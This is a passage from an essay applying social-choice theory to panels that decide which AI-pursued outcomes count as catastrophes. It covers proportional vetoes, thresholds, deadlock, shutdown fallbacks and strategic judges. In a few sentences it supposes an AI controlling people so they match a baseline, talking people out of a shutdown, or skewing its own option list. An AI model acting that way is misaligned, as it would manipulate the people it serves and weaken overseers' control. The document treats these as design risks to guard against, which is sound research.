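Requiring five vetoes to reject an outcome is enough for a panel of 100 but far too few for a panel of 1,000, so the requirement has to be a share of the panel. At 5%, or 50 vetoes out of 1,000, practically no harmless outcome is rejected.

These figures again assume that odd verdicts are independent. Unusual convictions often come from a religious sect or political movement whose members would condemn the same outcomes. If such a movement makes up 6% of the population, a threshold of 5% will often give it a veto. Raising the threshold solves that problem but removes protection from other groups of the same size, including an ethnic minority that an outcome would destroy. No threshold can separate the two groups, because a threshold depends only on how many people object, not on why they object or how much else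 they want to forbid.

### Moulin's proportional veto

Another approach is to ration vetoes. In a procedure that Mueller proposed in 1978, the list contains one more option than there are voters, and each voter in turn vetoes the option they like least, leaving one. Hervé Moulin extended the idea in 1981 to groups of any size and lists of any length. Under his proportional veto, a group with a given share of the voters can rule out almost the same share of the options.

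Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the exact definition. With n voters and m options, a group of t voters can veto

v(t) = ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The group blocks an option if all its members prefer the same m − v(t) other options to it. The proportional veto core contains every option that no group blocks, and Moulin proved that it always contains at least one.

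Suppose the panel of 100 considers three futures for AI successors: they replace humanity, they coexist with it, or a ban prevents anyone from ever building them. The 62 judges who condemn replacement rank coexistence first, a ban second, and replacement last. The other 38 rank replacement first, coexistence second, and a ban last.

- The 62 can veto ⌈1.86⌉ − 1 = 1 option. They all prefer both other futures to replacement, so they block it.
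- The 38 can veto ⌈1.14⌉ − 1 = 1 option. They all prefer both other futures to a ban, so they block that.
- To block coexistence, either group would need two futures that all its members prefer to it. The 38 have only one and the 62 have none, so coexistence survives.

A majority can lose its favourite option under this rule. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 people rank one of three options first and 40 rank it last, and on their definition the 40 can block it. They suggest that this may be right for settling an armed dispute, where the majority's favourite is unlikely to stop the violence, but less suitable for electing a president, because 60% of the public would constantly challenge the initiatives of a president chosen this way.

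Limiting vetoes helps a panel that includes extremists because nobody can forbid everything. If the AI considers 1,000 options, one judge out of 100 can veto only nine, however many that judge condemns. Ten hostile judges can together veto 99. They would probably veto the options that are best for everyone else, but 901 would remain, and any ten people threatened by those remaining options would have 99 vetoes of their own.

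### Adapting the proportional veto to verdicts

Moulin's rule needs rankings, which judges who only condemn or clear don't supply. Filling in the missing rankings arbitrarily can select an option that no voter approves. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with four options, a, b, c and d, and three voters, who approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Each voter disapproves of a and one other option. If each voter's ranking happens to put that other option last, the voters veto b, c and d, leaving only a.

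Halpern and colleagues instead give every voter m points, where m is the number of options, to spread evenly over the options they disapprove of. The option with the fewest points wins. In the running example, which has six outcomes, a judge who condemns all six gives each one point, while a judge who condemns only extinction gives it six. A designer could class an outcome as a catastrophe if it received more than n points, where n is the number of judges. The judges hand out at most nm points, so at least one outcome would always remain permitted. On a panel of 100, judges who condemn half of all outcomes give each of those outcomes two points, so it would take 51 such judges to forbid one. If judges condemn only one outcome in a hundred, two of them would be enough.

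This favors judges who condemn few outcomes, which is fair only if the number they condemn reflects their attitude rather than the contents of the list. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an election in which one party runs 20 candidates and the other runs two. Supporters of the larger party approve more candidates without being any more flexible. Similarly, if most of the listed outcomes threaten one community, its members will condemn most of them, and their verdict on any particular outcome will carry little weight.

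The closest match to a standard of catastrophe comes from a project funded by ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to when people both rank the options and report which ones they find acceptable. They point out that a simple count can't distinguish scattered objections from those of a cohesive minority that ranks an option near the bottom. Under one of their rules, a group of t people out of n can block an option only if every member disapproves of it and they all prefer more than a 1 − t/n share of the other options to it. Thirty members of a threatened minority might therefore be able to block an option that thirty judges with nothing in common usually could not.

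This rule sometimes permits options that hardly anyone approves, because their opponents cannot agree on enough better ones. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that divides the size of the objecting group by the number of people who approve the option, rather than by the size of the whole panel. This version gives small groups roughly proportional power and requires approval from at least half the voters for an option to pass.

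| Group on a panel of 100 | Share of options it can block under the proportional rule | Share it can block under the approval-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 34 | 34% | 52% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |

The researchers tested the rules on 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions. People had ranked the answers and could flag any as unacceptable. In 50 sets, a simple majority threshold let through an answer that a cohesive minority was entitled to block. In 52 sets, the proportional rule let through an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The approval-weighted rule avoids both failures by design, which makes it promising for a panel on catastrophes. However, the test used chatbot answers rather than futures, and the researchers assumed that everyone reported their views truthfully. They also leave open whether a similar rule exists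 for stricter standards, such as requiring two thirds to approve.

### Who writes the list of options

All these proportional rules depend on which outcomes are listed. Under the approval-weighted rule, the 30 judges who condemn the end of organised religion can block it only if they all prefer more than 1 − 30/70, or 57%, of the listed outcomes to it. With six outcomes listed, that means at least four of the other five. But the list includes human extinction, permanent dictatorship and replacement by AI, which most believers would presumably find even worse, so the 30 would fail to block it. If the list contained a thousand mostly pleasant futures, they could easily block it. A fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, because it classifies each outcome only by the verdicts on that outcome.

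In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) treat this dependence as useful when an AI model writes the options. They use the proportional veto to choose statements that a divided group can share. If a model writes a neutral statement 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%, even a small minority can block the insults. But if half of the model's statements were insulting, a minority of 10% could not block them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that voters must broadly accept how the model generates options.

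Their experiments with simulated voters also give a reason not to let a language model simply write the compromise. They measured roughly what share of voters one would have to ignore before no group could block a statement. For conservative voters on abortion, the share was about 28% when the model had only the topic and 11% when it also had descriptions of the voters. It was about 0.1% under a rule in which all voters eliminate statements at the same time and at equal speed, each starting with the one they like least.

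For catastrophes, whoever controls the list of outcomes could weaken a minority's veto by adding many that are even worse for that minority. An AI that generates its own options could do this without anyone intending it. A designer who uses a proportional veto therefore needs to settle the method for generating options before the judges vote. A fixed threshold could also keep an outcome from becoming acceptable merely because the list contains something worse.

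## What happens when every option, including doing nothing, is condemned

Under the single-veto rule, the AI may pursue an outcome only if every judge clears it. If A_i is the set of outcomes that judge i clears, the permitted set is the overlap of all these sets:

P = A_1 ∩ A_2 ∩ … ∩ A_n.

Even if each judge clears many outcomes, there may be none that every judge clears. In the running example, two judges condemn the outcome where the AI does nothing, because people die of diseases it could have cured, and at least 30 judges condemn each of the other five outcomes. This rules out every outcome, even though some outcome will occur whatever the AI does.

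Adding a better option may not help. Suppose we add a seventh outcome, in which the AI cures the diseases and otherwise leaves people alone. Ninety-nine judges accept it, but one condemns it because he regards any use of powerful AI as a catastrophe, so the permitted set is still empty. No judge on this panel is hostile or confused. The set can be emptied by just two judges, one who thinks it monstrous to let people die and another who thinks it monstrous to rely on such a machine.

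Higher thresholds make an empty set less likely. Suppose every judge clears at least one of m outcomes. Each judge then condemns at most m − 1, so the whole panel casts at most n(m − 1) condemning verdicts. Condemning all m outcomes takes at least mk verdicts, so at least one outcome stays open whenever

k > n(1 − 1/m).

A panel of 100 can condemn every outcome on a list of two when k = 34. The list needs at least three outcomes for this to happen when k = 51, and at least four when k = 67.

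An emergency could produce the two-outcome case. Suppose a pandemic will kill hundreds of millions of people unless the AI puts everyone under constant surveillance. Sixty judges condemn letting the pandemic happen, and the other 40 condemn the surveillance. Both outcomes are catastrophes under k = 34, only the pandemic is under k = 51, and neither is under k = 67. Requiring two thirds of judges to clear an outcome, as k = 34 does, can therefore leave an AI without a permitted option when people most need it to act.

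### Why doing nothing is a substantive choice

Telling the AI to do nothing whenever the panel is deadlocked settles the dispute in favour of any judge who is content with the default outcome, though many people would choose this rule and it sounds neutral. Such a judge can secure the default by vetoing every other option, but vetoes can't secure any outcome for a judge who condemns the default. In the running example, the diseases go uncured even though two judges want them cured.

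Doing nothing also allows harm that is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky describes ageing as a background rule of the present world, under which everyone grows weaker and sicker and then dies. He calls it the opposite of what he would prefer. If people had never aged, a panel would surely condemn an AI's plan to introduce ageing.

The default can also get worse while the AI waits. *A list of core AI safety problems* includes the problem that somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. If that led to human extinction, an AI that could have prevented it but did nothing would have allowed an outcome that 96 of the 100 judges condemn.

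There are still good reasons to treat the default differently. Judges know the present world much better than any future an AI might build, so their verdicts on the present are probably more reliable. A society that waits can usually act later, whereas it cannot undo extinction. But waiting is irreversible for the people who die in the meantime, and they are the people the two judges have in mind.

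### Four ways out

A designer could exempt the default outcome from judgement. The permitted set is then never empty, but under the single veto it contains only the default, even after the cure is added to the list. Dalrymple, commenting as davidad, says his own approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing. He thinks designers could still specify some ambitious tasks without causing paralysis. His example is robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and talk to people only from a highly structured script.

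The standard could instead count only the harm that an outcome adds to the default. Doing nothing adds none, so the AI is always allowed to do nothing, and the complaint about untreated diseases no longer counts. Dalrymple reasons this way about acts that violate a person's boundaries. Failing to take a beneficial action, he writes, "is not a counterfactual impact", meaning that it doesn't change what would have happened anyway. He would address the complaint separately, through constructive tasks such as supplying clean water.

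Counting only added harm can also keep partial improvements from being condemned. If the AI cured half the diseases, the two judges might still condemn the result because the other half kept killing people, although nobody would be worse off than under the default. The full cure is harder to classify. It makes nobody ill or poor, so it passes if only such harms count, but it fails if the lone objector can count the use of AI as a harm in itself.

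The designer must also decide which differences from the default matter. Dalrymple would penalize an AI for departing from a baseline world without powerful AI. A commenter pointed out that even useful work will have butterfly effects on the future, so it could count against the AI. The penalty could also give the AI a reason to control people so that they behave as predicted in the baseline. To address this, Dalrymple would have the AI treat human decisions as too uncertain for reliable probabilities, so that the best way to limit divergence is to leave people alone. This reduces the incentive to control people but leaves open how to weigh the side effects of useful work.

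A more active fallback is to pursue the least condemned outcome, which means raising the threshold to one more than the lowest number of condemning verdicts. In the original example the lowest number is two, so the threshold rises to three and the AI does nothing. With the cure on the list, the lowest number is one, and the AI cures the diseases. But a difference of one verdict may depend only on who happens to sit on the panel, and the least condemned outcome can still be terrible. If the list contained only extinction and permanent dictatorship, the AI would set up the dictatorship, because 88 judges condemn it and 96 condemn extinction. Dalrymple mentions a related danger, that an AI could lock the world into "some least-harmful path" and determine far more about the future than safety requires. As a fail-safe, he would give the AI goals that cover only a limited time.

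In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should stop and hand the question back when people's wishes are too chaotic. He describes two sources of chaos. "Spread" means that what someone would want is unpredictable. "Muddle" means that their wishes contradict each other, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. When there is too much chaos, the AI leaves the problem pending rather than guess, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

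A panel that condemns both acting and not acting is muddled in much the same way, even if each judge is consistent. In the short run, shutting down helps the patients no more than doing nothing, but it alerts people to the deadlock so they can change the options, the panel or the threshold. They need a different rule for that decision, because the single-veto rule could deadlock it again. Shutting down may also be dangerous once people depend on the AI. If it runs the water supply, a sudden shutdown could itself be a catastrophe, so the designer would need to plan a handover.

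| Way out | Result for the six original outcomes | Result if the cure is also on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the default | The AI does nothing | The AI does nothing |
| Count only harm added to the default | The AI does nothing | The AI may cure the diseases, unless the objector's moral complaint counts as harm |
| Pursue the least condemned outcome | The AI does nothing | The AI cures the diseases |
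| Shut down and ask people | The AI stops and people decide | The AI stops and people decide |

Dalrymple's list includes a shutdown timer, which could combine the last two. Nothing that happened after the timer expired would affect the AI's score, so the AI would have no reason to talk people out of letting it expire, and they could change course at regular intervals. An AI that cured diseases for a year and then stopped would help many patients before the panel reconsidered. This works only if the outcome leaves people able to reconsider, which rules it out for extinction or dictatorship.

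### Dalrymple's baseline and Cederborg's objection

Dalrymple has also proposed comparing outcomes with a baseline separately for each person. An outcome is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If u_i(x) measures how good outcome x is for person i, and b is the baseline, the condition is

u_i(x) ≥ u_i(b) for every person i,

with a strict gain for at least one of them. In his list, he asks for plans that come as near as they can to being fair Pareto improvements for every citizen, judged by each citizen's own values and also by impersonal well-being. To choose a plan, he would look for a Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would expect if the negotiations failed. In that event, one person drawn at random would decide.

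In the comments, Cederborg objected that letting a random person decide gives fanatics enormous bargaining power, as in his argument about parliamentary CEV. In reply, davidad explained that the person drawn would choose only which Pareto improvement to carry out, measured against a world with no superintelligence. Torturing heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so nobody could choose it.

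Cederborg accepted that this rules out torture but argued that it rules out everything else too. He imagines two men, Gregg and Jeff, who believe that a powerful AI has a moral duty to punish heretics and that an AI that neglects this duty is intolerable. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic according to at least one of them. Any improvement in anyone's life therefore makes the world worse in Gregg's view or in Jeff's, and neither man will change his mind in exchange for more influence over the future. With two such people among billions, no Pareto improvements would exist.

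Inaction can fail the test along with every other option because the baseline is a world with no superintelligence. Gregg can judge even an idle AI to be worse than that baseline, because it exists and punishes nobody. If the baseline were instead the default outcome, in which the AI exists and does nothing, inaction would be identical to the baseline and nobody could be worse off under it. The AI would then always have one acceptable option, but Gregg and Jeff could still block all the others.

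Their objections count only because Dalrymple wants plans to be improvements by each person's own standards. Curing a heretic does not make Gregg ill or poor, so the designers could ignore his complaint by looking only at well-being. Dalrymple's wording also allows a plan that only comes close to a Pareto improvement. Either way, the designers would be deciding whose convictions to discount.

Cederborg warns that leaving some people out could be worse than having no option that everyone accepts. In his example, Bob wants the AI to hurt heretics, who he thinks are half of humanity, and Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible. If only these two count, every Pareto improvement makes the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better, because Bob insists on the punishment and Dave accepts it as long as the average quality of life rises. If life without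 a superintelligence would be bad for everyone, Dave could accept very cruel treatment of the heretics. A rule that protected everyone's well-being, including that of people with no say in the bargaining, would block this.

People as unbending as Gregg and Jeff are presumably very rare. If one person in 100,000 were like them, a random panel of 100 would have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one. They are therefore a serious problem for a plan that every person on Earth must accept, but a small one for a panel. The two judges who condemn inaction and the one who condemns the cure are much more likely to deadlock a panel.

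### What supermajorities can guarantee when judges compare outcomes

Economists have studied a similar deadlock in groups that compare options two at a time and switch whenever enough members prefer the alternative. Suppose the panel ranks three futures for AI successors.

| Number of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Replacement of humanity | Coexistence | A ban |
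| 33 | Coexistence | A ban | Replacement of humanity |
| 34 | A ban | Replacement of humanity | Coexistence |

Here 67 judges prefer replacement to coexistence, 66 prefer coexistence to a ban, and 67 prefer a ban to replacement. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which each option loses to another. If switching options required 67 votes, the cycle would stop at the ban, because only 66 judges prefer coexistence to it.

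The more options there are, the larger the supermajority needed to prevent cycles. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, considers N options and N equal groups of voters, who rank the options in the same circular order but each start from a different one. For every option, there is then another that a share 1 − 1/N of voters prefer, which is 83% for six options and 99% for 100. No fixed supermajority short of unanimity therefore prevents cycles for every number of options.

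The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved a general version in 1979. A group of judges is winning if it has enough votes to replace one option with another. An option is beaten if every member of some winning group prefers the same alternative to it. A rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups with no judge belonging to all of them. The theorem assumes that no judge's preferences are circular. If a finite list has fewer options than the Nakamura number, at least one option is always unbeaten. If it has at least that many, some combination of preferences leaves every option beaten.

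For a rule that needs q votes out of n, where q is more than half of n but less than n, the Nakamura number is usually

⌈n / (n − q)⌉.

| Votes needed to switch, out of 100 | Nakamura number | Longest list on which some option is always unbeaten |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 84 | 7 | 6 |
| 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | infinite | any finite list |

An AI will consider far more than 99 outcomes, so only unanimity guarantees an unbeaten option for every possible set of preferences. But if every judge must agree to a switch, one who is content with the current situation can block it.

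Much smaller majorities can be enough if people think sufficiently alike. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) proved in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that a 64% requirement eliminates all cycles under two conditions, one on each person's preferences and one on how preferences vary across the population. In a simple case that meets both conditions, options are points in a space whose dimensions are political issues, and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal point. Ideal points are densest in one region, and their density falls away from it at a rate that never slows, so there is no second cluster. The 64% is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, rounded up.

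Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no alternative can get 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite. They extended Duncan Black's 1948 result that some option beats every other by simple majority if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The cycle over AI successors violates this condition. If the line runs from a ban through coexistence to replacement, the 34 judges in the last group prefer both ends to the middle.

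The 64% result also does not guarantee anything for a panel split into two camps with opposed ideals, because the judges' ideals then form two clusters. Its conditions are most plausible when judges disagree moderately around a shared centre, which is also when a deadlock is least worrying.

These theorems apply only partly to yes-or-no verdicts. Verdicts cannot produce a cycle, because outcomes can always be ordered by how many judges condemn them. But they can leave no outcome permitted, and the same arithmetic gives the lowest threshold that prevents this. For a panel of 100 judging six outcomes, that threshold is k = 84, provided each judge clears at least one outcome. This condition can fail, because a judge may condemn every outcome, whereas someone who ranks them always puts something at the top. The 64% result has no counterpart for verdicts, which do not show how close the outcomes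 are to one another or to each judge's ideal, so it is not a reason to set k at 64.

The theorems apply directly if the AI compares each new outcome with the current situation and resets that baseline after every step. If four groups of 25 judges rank four options in MacIver's circular pattern, 75 judges will prefer the next option to whichever one the AI has reached. The AI could then keep cycling through the options even if each move needed 67 votes. A fixed default prevents this because the panel compares every outcome with the same baseline. But that baseline becomes harder to estimate each year, since nobody can observe how the world would have gone without the AI's earlier actions.

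## Judges who misreport their verdicts

The calculations so far assume that every judge reports what she really thinks. But a judge might call an outcome catastrophic when she finds it acceptable, or acceptable when she thinks it catastrophic, to get something she wants. What she can gain by misreporting depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on what the AI does with the panel's answers.

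### Why one isolated question rewards sincerity

Suppose a panel answers a single yes-or-no question with threshold k, and one judge wants the panel's classification to match her own opinion. Let j be the number of other judges who condemn the outcome.

- If j ≥ k, the outcome is a catastrophe whatever she says.
- If j ≤ k − 2, the outcome is permitted whatever she says.
- If j = k − 1, her verdict decides.

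A judge's false verdict therefore changes the classification only if exactly k − 1 others condemn, and then it produces the classification she does not want. She can't gain by lying and might lose, so she doesn't need to guess how the others will vote. The proof works for every k from 1 to n, including the single veto.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, prove a general version for groups that answer many questions. They call a rule manipulable if a judge who disagrees with the group's answer to some question could change it to her own by misreporting her judgments. Among rules that accept every combination of consistent judgments, the ones that nobody can manipulate are exactly those that satisfy independence (only the verdicts on a question affect its answer) and monotonicity (extra support never overturns an answer). A fixed threshold satisfies both.

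Some alternatives to a fixed threshold can reward judges for misreporting. Under the points rule of Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, a judge who condemns both extinction and dictatorship on a list of six outcomes gives each three points. If she falsely clears dictatorship, extinction gets all six. Proportional vetoes protect minorities, but they also create this opportunity to misreport.

Dietrich and List also distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so. Their example is an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but does not want the group to say so, because that would raise his taxes. Similarly, a judge with shares in a company that builds AI successors might believe they would be a catastrophe but vote that they would not. The sincerity proof does not cover her, because she wants the panel to get the answer wrong, and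 no method of counting verdicts can detect that.

### Condemning acceptable rivals

An AI forbidden to pursue one outcome will usually pursue another, which gives even a judge with no outside interests a reason to lie. Suppose its designers tell it to pursue the first permitted item on a list of three: coexistence with AI successors, a ban on building them, and the replacement of humanity. If all 100 judges are sincere, they all clear coexistence and the ban, 62 condemn replacement, and the AI pursues coexistence. But one judge who finds coexistence acceptable would much prefer a ban, so she condemns coexistence to get the AI to pursue the ban instead.

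Under the single veto, she succeeds on her own. She needs 33 allies when k = 34, 50 when k = 51 and 66 when k = 67. Nobody can prove that she lied, because a judge with unusual views might sincerely condemn coexistence. Under the veto, she could even condemn everything except her favourite, and she would get it unless somebody else condemned it.

If a judge who prefers the ban threatens to condemn coexistence, a judge who prefers coexistence can threaten to condemn the ban in return. If both carry out their threats under the single veto, no outcome on the list is left. Suppose each judge values their own favourite at 3, the other's favourite at 2, and the fallback at 0. Once one has irrevocably condemned the other's favourite, the other does best to give way and take 2. Each therefore wants to commit first, but if both commit, both get 0. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

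No rule removes the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule, except a dictatorship, that accepts every set of rankings, always chooses one winner, and could choose any of at least three options. Dietrich and List extend this result to logically connected questions. A designer can still make lying harder. Judges who don't know which permitted outcome the AI would choose next can't tell which rivals to condemn. A long list of outcomes also helps if it contains many versions of each future, because an AI forbidden to pursue one form of coexistence will move to a nearly identical one. A judge who wants to ban coexistence would then have to condemn every version of it.

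### Selling vetoes and threatening to use them

A judge can also trade her verdict for something unrelated to the outcomes. Suppose coexistence is worth 10 to each of the 100 judges compared with the AI doing nothing, or 1,000 in total. Under the single veto, one judge threatens to condemn it unless the others pay her. The others would lose 990 between them, so they could afford a large payment. But every judge has the same veto. If each insists on coming away with 11, the demands add up to 1,100, which is more than the 1,000 available, and the panel condemns an outcome that all its members want. This is Buchanan and Tullock's holdout problem. When k = 34, a lone judge can't make this threat, because 34 judges would have to hold out together.

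The judge would lose her own 10 if she carried out the threat, so the others might reasonably refuse to give in. They should take her more seriously if she is happy for the AI to do nothing, or if the panel will vote on many more outcomes and she wants a reputation for keeping her word. The fallback for a deadlocked panel therefore affects bargaining even when the panel reaches agreement. If the fallback is inaction, the judges who like inaction can demand the most from the others.

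Outsiders may also try to buy verdicts. A secret ballot normally discourages this because the buyer can't check how a judge voted. But under the single veto, someone who pays for clearance can check, since an outcome is cleared only if every judge clears it. If it instead takes k judges to condemn an outcome, with k greater than one, up to k − 1 judges could take the money and vote to condemn, and the outcome would still be cleared. The buyer wouldn't know which judges had done so, or even how many if the panel kept the count secret.

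*When Consensus Acquits* concludes that if a court's judges may have been captured, the optimal rule is to acquit when they vote unanimously to convict and to accept a conviction only when at least one judge dissents. This is because an honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the judges are unanimous. The paper gives the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, as an example of a court with this rule.

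The same reasoning applies to a unanimous clearance. In the threshold calculations, each of eleven balanced judges condemns 80% of catastrophes and 20% of harmless outcomes, and one outcome in a hundred is a catastrophe. If all eleven sincerely clear an outcome, the chance that it is a catastrophe is about 1 in 415 million. If there is also a 1% chance that somebody has bribed all eleven to clear the outcome, and that chance is the same for catastrophes and harmless outcomes, the figure rises to about 1 in 940. That is high enough to justify condemning the outcome if a missed catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A real briber would have more reason to pay for clearing a catastrophe than a harmless outcome, which would raise the chance further.

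### Judges who vote against their own evidence

Judges may misreport even when they all want the right answer and nobody has paid them. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks discovered this problem in the theory of juries. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* (2022), they found that a juror who considers when her vote would decide the case can have a reason to vote against her own evidence. If all jurors reason this way, the group can be less accurate than one juror deciding alone.

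Under the single veto, a judge's verdict matters only if all the others clear the outcome. One of the eleven balanced judges sees signs of a catastrophe and considers the case where her verdict matters. In that case, the other ten have all cleared the outcome, and if they were sincere, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 26 million, even given the signs she saw. She should therefore clear the outcome too, so the panel never learns what she saw.

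If every judge ignored her own alarm, though, clearing verdicts would carry no information. A lone alarm would then imply a 3.9% chance of a catastrophe, which is well worth acting on. Neither always condemning nor never condemning is stable, so the judges settle in between. Let s be the probability that an alarmed judge condemns, and keep a missed catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. She is indifferent between the two verdicts when

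(4/99) × ((1 − 0.8s) / (1 − 0.2s))^10 = 1/1,000.

The left side gives the odds of a catastrophe if she is alarmed and the other ten judges vote to clear. The right side gives the odds at which condemning and clearing have the same expected loss. The solution is s ≈ 0.47, so an alarmed judge votes to condemn slightly less than half the time.

| Rule and behaviour of eleven balanced judges | Catastrophes missed | Harmless outcomes condemned |
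|---|---|---|
| Single veto, sincere verdicts | 1 in 49 million | 91% |
| Single veto, strategic verdicts | 0.6% | 66% |
| 5 of 11, sincere verdicts | 0.2% | 5% |

The veto loses most of its protection against missed catastrophes but still condemns two thirds of harmless outcomes. It now does worse than a threshold of 5 on both kinds of error. Adding judges makes the results slightly worse. On a panel of 100, an alarmed judge condemns only 6% of the time, and the panel misses 0.7% of catastrophes and condemns 70% of harmless outcomes.

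Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, found the same pattern in criminal juries. A unanimous vote to convict corresponds to a unanimous vote to clear an outcome, so convicting an innocent person corresponds to missing a catastrophe. In their model, a jury that must be unanimous can be likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

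A badly chosen threshold gives judges a strategic reason to vote against their evidence. With k = 5, a judge's verdict changes the outcome only when exactly four of the other ten condemn. In that case, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 400 if she is alarmed, so she should condemn, and about 1 in 6,300 if she isn't, so she should clear. Either way, her best verdict is the sincere one. The same is true for the eleven reluctant judges under a single veto, which is the best rule for them. A designer who knows the judges' error rates can remove this reason for misreporting by setting the threshold that makes the fewest serious mistakes. Without those rates, the designer can't tell whether the judges have a reason to suppress their evidence.

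Real people do suppress their own evidence when they vote, though the results are less bad than the theory predicts. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested jury voting in a laboratory with groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of participants voted to convict although their own evidence pointed to innocence. Yet the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. A model in which people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake could account for both findings.

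Mistakes can help the panel catch catastrophes by breaking up unanimous votes to clear them. Suppose each of the eleven strategic judges accidentally condemns 5% of the outcomes she means to clear. The panel then misses about 0.3% of catastrophes instead of 0.6%, but it condemns 81% of harmless outcomes. Some of the caution of a real veto may therefore come from judges' mistakes, which a designer could hardly rely on.

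Judges can reason strategically without exact probabilities, which nobody can give them for unprecedented futures. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld the probabilities from their participants and found strategic voting much like that in earlier experiments.

Two features of real trials, mistrials and communication among jurors, weaken the argument against unanimity, as Coughlan (2000) argues in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. Where acquittal must be unanimous too, a lone dissenter causes a mistrial. Her vote then affects the result whether everyone else wants to convict or to acquit, so she can no longer infer that the others saw signs of guilt just because her vote matters. A panel could copy this by letting one condemning verdict send an outcome back for study instead of forbidding it.

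Judges who share a goal can pool their evidence by talking before they vote, so nobody has to infer it from the votes. But judges with different goals may mislead one another, and the voting rule affects how much they can gain from speaking at all. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought.

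### Averages, medians and exaggeration

A panel could ask for severity scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, hoping to learn how strongly each judge feels. Suppose five judges score an outcome from 0 to 10, and the rule counts it as a catastrophe if the average reaches 5. Their sincere scores are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, which average 4.6, so the outcome does not count as a catastrophe. If the last judge reports 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 5 and it does.

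The judge who scored it 2 can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average back to 4.6. If every judge exaggerates this way, those who want the outcome forbidden all report 10 and the rest all report 0. The average then shows only how many judges are on each side, without the extra information the scores were supposed to collect. With five judges, it reaches 5 only when at least three report 10, so the scoring system has become simple majority rule.

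The median, or middle score, resists this. The median of the sincere scores is 4. If the judge who scored the outcome 8 reports 10, or any other number from 4 upwards, the median stays at 4. Reporting a number below 4 would lower it, when she wants it higher. Judges who scored below the median can't move it closer to their own scores either. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, with medians of this kind, no judge gains by misreporting if each wants the result as close as possible to her own score.

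But a median of at least 5 means that at least three of the five judges gave a score of 5 or more, so this is still majority rule on whether the outcome deserves a 5. Similarly, using the k-th highest score instead of the median amounts to requiring at least k judges to give a score of 5 or more. Combining scores this way lets the designer choose the cutoff score later, but it gives no extra weight to a judge who is horrified.

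### Pressure to agree

Some judges misreport because they don't want to stand alone. When a group can act only if everyone agrees, the last objectors hold up everyone else. They may give in without changing their minds, which creates a false consensus.

Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, measured how often this might happen on real juries, using questionnaires that 3,497 jurors in four American cities filled in after felony trials in 2000 and 2001. One question asked what the juror would have decided as a "one-person jury". In 38% of the juries, at least one juror would have decided differently from the jury as a whole. Other ways of measuring the jury's verdict gave figures as high as 54%.

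| What the dissenting juror would have decided | Dissenters | Held out and hung the jury | Went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquit, when the majority favoured conviction | 167 | 59 (35%) | 108 (65%) |
| Convict, when the majority favoured acquittal | 184 | 23 (12.5%) | 161 (87.5%) |

The first row is the closest parallel to the single veto, because those jurors could each have blocked a conviction alone. If lone objectors on a catastrophe panel behaved like them, about two-thirds of vetoes would never be cast.

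Some of the 269 who went along were not hiding their opinions. The question was ambiguous, and Waters and Hans note that some jurors may have reported what they thought before hearing the others, or what they would have done without the judge's legal instructions. Persuasion and pressure probably both influenced the jurors who went along. More than 40% of them had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of other jurors. They were also less certain of their votes and more likely to say there had been too little time to express their views.

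Dissenters hold out more easily when others dissent with them. On juries that reached a verdict, the usual number of dissenters was one, but half of the hung juries had three or more. A rule that requires several condemning verdicts therefore puts less pressure on any one person, and it still works if one of them gives in. Secret ballots may also help. Among dissenters who favoured acquittal, those who held out were more likely to have served on juries that used secret ballots, although such juries may have differed in other ways.

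### Strategic feedback in AI training

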